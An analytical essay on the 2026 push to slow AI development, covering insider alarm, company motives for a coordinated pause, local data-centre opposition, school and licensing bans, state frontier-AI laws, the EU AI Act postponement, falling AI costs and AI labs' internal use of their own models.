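Mass alarm cannot explain how this began. About half of Americans had been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, and such steady concern does not by itself account for a sudden change. Anthropic's warning, the restrictions on new models and "Pacing the Frontier" all came before Coxon's post brought the subject to a huge audience. On 6 September, the writer Sloan (2026) observed in *Pacing consensus* that industry leaders were starting to agree on an issue with "absolutely no political red meat".

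Public attention may have had more influence later in September. The ban bill appeared that month, and Trump signed the Accord three weeks after Coxon resigned, with midterm elections approaching and data centres already unpopular. One would expect this order of events if politicians were responding to voters. But officials also had other reasons to act, since Bessent had been arranging the incident channel with Chinese officials before the summit and the companies had asked for government help in July.

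Incidents explain more of the timing. The government began restricting models after Anthropic disclosed what its unreleased model could do, and OpenAI paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face. Before the break-in, Zvi had opposed forcing companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models. However, "Pacing the Frontier" came out only a week after the break-in. Rival companies would have struggled to agree on its wording and collect more than 1,200 signatures that quickly if many of their staff had not already been worried.

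Insiders seem to have become afraid before the incidents. Anthropic's warning in June was about the speed of its own research, and Pachocki based his expectations for AI on results inside OpenAI. The incidents then gave these people concrete examples to cite and gave officials a reason to listen. A shift among a few thousand employees and officials was enough to produce warnings, talks, some voluntary restraint and a few temporary orders. It has not produced a binding limit on training, and these events cannot show whether a wider shift in public mood would have.

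### The companies' own interests

Commercial interest could also explain what company leaders said. If every company pauses at once, the leader keeps its lead. Fudan University points out that on 1 June Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and three days later called for a coordinated pause. Evidence that Claude was speeding up the company's research could both alarm governments and impress investors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of wanting government protection from cheaper open models. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", though by July his own company was endorsing the call for a coordinated pause.

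The suspicion is reasonable but does not fit everyone. Coxon gave up his shares. Employees of Google and Meta also signed the July statement, and they would gain little from protecting Anthropic's lead. The lobbying Bores describes is better evidence of self-interest than the date of a share filing, because it shows what a company does when somebody tries to constrain it.

A slowdown could be useful even if the companies supporting it had mixed motives. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, and its support still helped the ozone treaty. But companies might shape the rules to keep out new competitors while leaving their own most dangerous research unrestricted. An agreement that limited the leading companies' training first would be much harder to dismiss as protection for them.

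The suspicion could matter most in China, whatever the companies' real motives are. The Fudan analysis, from a Chinese university, describes an American company's call for a pause as an attempt to build its brand and extend its advantage. If Chinese officials agree, they have little reason to accept a freeze while the United States is ahead. They would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or published research, and Trump's stated wish to preserve the American lead makes either difficult to offer.

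## 2023 to 2026: laws, bans and costs that slow AI without worldwide agreement

Even without a worldwide consensus, AI would probably spread more slowly than its makers want, because school districts, licensing boards, local councils and cautious employers are already holding it back for their own reasons. Habryka hoped in 2023 that this sort of "molasses" might provide an extra ten years. Delays of known length have mostly lasted from a few months to about two years. They mainly affect how people use AI, while the danger Soares describes comes from building more capable systems. Data centre delays are the main exception, because companies need data centres both to build AI systems and to run them.

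### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly in the United States. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites a count by the publication Heatmap, which found that local opposition ended two projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give its figures for the first half of 2026. Relae, a climate company, counts only cancellations. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports its figures for the third quarter of that year.

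| 2026 | What the group counted | Projects | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September | Cancelled (Relae) | 16 | $64 billion |

The last row is lower partly because Relae does not count delays. Its count more than doubled, from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

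In November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other measures. Places where residents are already angry are more likely to hold such votes, so the results probably exaggerate national opposition.

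New York went furthest of any state. In July its governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped state permits for large new data centres for up to a year while regulators write standards for their use of power and water. The order covers sites that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). But ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the biggest data centres were mostly going elsewhere already. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month pause in the spring, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

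### How much construction is late

The effect on AI depends on how many of these projects developers would otherwise have built. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50% of the data centres due to open that year would open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power limits, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

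News outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's American data centres were delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data-centre forecasts. Over six months, the firm's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. They argue that opponents mostly defeat proposals that have no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. There are many such proposals. By April the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the grid's record demand.

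Opposition can delay even a well-funded project by years. Oracle told investors that a huge campus in New Mexico would start serving customers in the first half of 2027. State regulators postponed their decision on its gas turbines and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and Oracle's plans to change its application. Another state office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

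SemiAnalysis has a product to sell, but other evidence suggests it is closer to the truth about 2026. Innis (2026), in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies*, reported in February that delays had caused the first fall in construction in major North American markets since 2020. But construction had reached a record by mid-year, according to figures from the property company CBRE reported in Vincent (2026), *CBRE*. Only 1.4% of the space in the main markets was vacant, so companies would probably have used more if they could get it. The early proposals that opponents defeated in 2026 could matter more around 2028, when some might have opened.

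### Schools and licensed professions

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The two districts teach about 1.3 million of the country's roughly 50 million public school pupils, and students in both can still use chatbots at home. New York City had earlier blocked ChatGPT on school networks, in January 2023, but dropped that policy about four months later.

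Professional licensing can delay AI for much longer, because it has no end date. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan for a chatbot to advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, after its founder said state bar officials had threatened to prosecute him. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, though licensed therapists may still use AI for office work. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading medical scans, but hospitals still generally need a radiologist to sign the report. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025.

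Licensing rules restrict who may sell a service or sign a document, but they do much less to stop a patient from asking a chatbot about a rash or a lawyer from using one to draft a letter. States can also make exceptions. In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

### State laws and the European postponement

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most capable models. Unlike the White House Accord, these laws are binding. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE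 Act* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

These requirements take staff time but don't make a developer wait for permission to train a model. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $1 million in about 13 minutes. The laws may matter more if an audit or incident report gives officials a reason to intervene.

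The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" uses of AI. These include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later. In July 2026 an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

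Companies therefore gained 16 more months to comply for most high-risk uses and 12 more for products. The main duties will start more than three years after the Act became law, unless governments postpone them again. The delay fits Soares's expectation that regulators need a long time to become a serious obstacle, and it shows that lawmakers can also reduce the obstacles to AI that they create.

### How fast people and firms adopt AI

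Adoption has been uneven even where no rule prevents it. The figures below come from Eurostat, Britain's ONS, the US Census Bureau and CNNIC, which runs China's internet registry:

| Group | Date | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | 2025 | 20% |
| Danish firms of that size | 2025 | 42% |
| Romanian firms of that size | 2025 | 5% |
| British firms | September 2025 | 23% |
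| American firms | late 2025 | about 18% |
| People aged 16 to 74 in the EU (generative AI) | 2025 | 33% |
| People in China (generative AI) | June 2025 | 37% |

The surveys define AI differently, so small gaps between countries mean little. Only 9% of British firms had used AI two years earlier, so use was rising quickly, and it is surely higher now. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. But about half of American adults still never used a chatbot in 2026, according to the Pew survey described earlier.

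The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that history should lead people to expect slow adoption of AI. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had retrained their workers and redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators will want evidence that it is safe.

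They also warn against judging AI adoption by the number of users. One survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so little that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions, which is harder to do with an electric motor. More importantly, they thought AI could speed up AI research long before it had spread through the economy. Later that year, people from both sides agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. So even Narayanan and Kapoor's historical argument doesn't show that superintelligence will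 arrive slowly, though it is a good argument about how long a hospital or an insurance company will take to reorganise around the AI that exists.

### How long a cost increase lasts

The price of using AI has been falling much faster than the price of chips, which Habryka had called an outlier. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. By mid-2026 a newer OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of AI has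 fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

A fall that fast soon cancels out a rule that makes AI more expensive. If a rule multiplies the cost by *m*, the price returns to its old level after

months = 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(13)

Estimates of the fall vary, however. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell only 3.2-fold a year on the AIME, a difficult maths contest. The table shows both rates:

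| Rule multiplies cost by | Offset if costs fall 13-fold a year | Offset if costs fall 3.2-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 24 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 47 months |

At the faster rate, regulators would have to raise costs another 13-fold every year just to keep the price of AI constant. By contrast, the nuclear industry's costs were already rising, and new rules added to them.

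The calculation applies only to rules that work by making AI more expensive to run. Falling prices don't weaken an outright ban, such as a school district's ban on chatbots, or a rule that makes a company wait two years for a permit.

It also assumes that the extra cost falls along with the price of AI, which is often wrong. Suppose a clinic pays $10,000 a year for an AI service, and a new rule requires it to spend another $90,000 on staff to check the results, raising its total cost tenfold. A year later the AI might cost about $770, but the clinic would still pay more than $90,000 in total. Rules that require human labour can therefore slow adoption for much longer than the table suggests, unless regulators let AI do the checking.

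The most capable models are another exception. Customers often want the newest model rather than last year's capabilities at a lower price, and *The Price of Progress* finds that running the best models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The eleven-month estimate also leaves out the cost of training. A rule that made large training runs ten times more expensive could delay a new model by much more than eleven months, or lead a company not to train it.

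### Companies that use their own models

An AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has access to it. The company doesn't need approval from a school district or a medical board, and its employees already know how the model works. Slow adoption elsewhere has little direct effect on this internal use.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added at Anthropic in September 2026, up from the roughly 80% the company reported in June, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. This increase doesn't mean research went 45 times faster, because more code is not always useful code and experiments still take time to run.

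Anthropic published a more relevant estimate that month in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the underlying ratings, so the exact share is doubtful, but such a large rise in six months probably reflects a real change. OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is also rising rapidly, according to Stewart.

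Judging by the 2025 figures, most firms in Europe and the United States were still not using AI when these changes happened. A country could have strict licensing, cautious hospitals and no AI in its schools, and still have a company using its models to build their successors.

### Revenue and electricity

The opposing argument is that developers depend on the rest of the economy for money, electricity and experience. Customers help pay for new models, so slow adoption means less revenue. Training also needs data centres and the electricity to run them, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls more computing power "the key to AI progress". Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers learn some things only when a product is in use, as makers of self-driving cars did on real roads.

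Companies' spending on computing isn't slowing, as it should be if friction were already depriving AI development of money. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Opponents stopped 16 American data centres in that quarter, but the computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled from the quarter before.

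Spending can outpace revenue while investors expect AI to keep spreading, so these figures don't prove that revenue is unimportant. American power companies also kept ordering reactors until their forecasts of demand fell, then nearly stopped ordering them within two years. The bans and licensing rules described here are unlikely to cause a similar loss of confidence, because schoolchildren bring in little revenue and programmers, who are among Anthropic's most important customers, need no licence to write code.

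Scarce electricity and data-centre space are a more serious limit. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If opposition and shortages had kept half of that year's new capacity from opening, capacity would have grown 1.8-fold. If growth had then returned to its old rate, capacity would have remained four to five months behind where it would otherwise have been. Losing a tenth of the new capacity would have caused a delay of less than a month.

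The delay would be much longer if this happened every year. Losing half of the new capacity each year for three years would leave the world with about six times its original computing power instead of 18 times, which is about 14 months behind. Better algorithms would make up some of the difference, because companies could do more with the chips they had.

Opponents have blocked far less than half of all new capacity, and blocking that much would be hard to sustain. A company that loses a vote in one county can apply in another. In the first half of 2026 Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, the traditional centre of the industry, in data-centre construction. But opposition is also spreading. Data Center Watch had counted 843 groups in 49 states by the summer, and there are similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Those groups mostly object to the use of power, water and land,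 so a developer that brought its own electricity and used little water might satisfy many of them and still use the site to train a more dangerous model.
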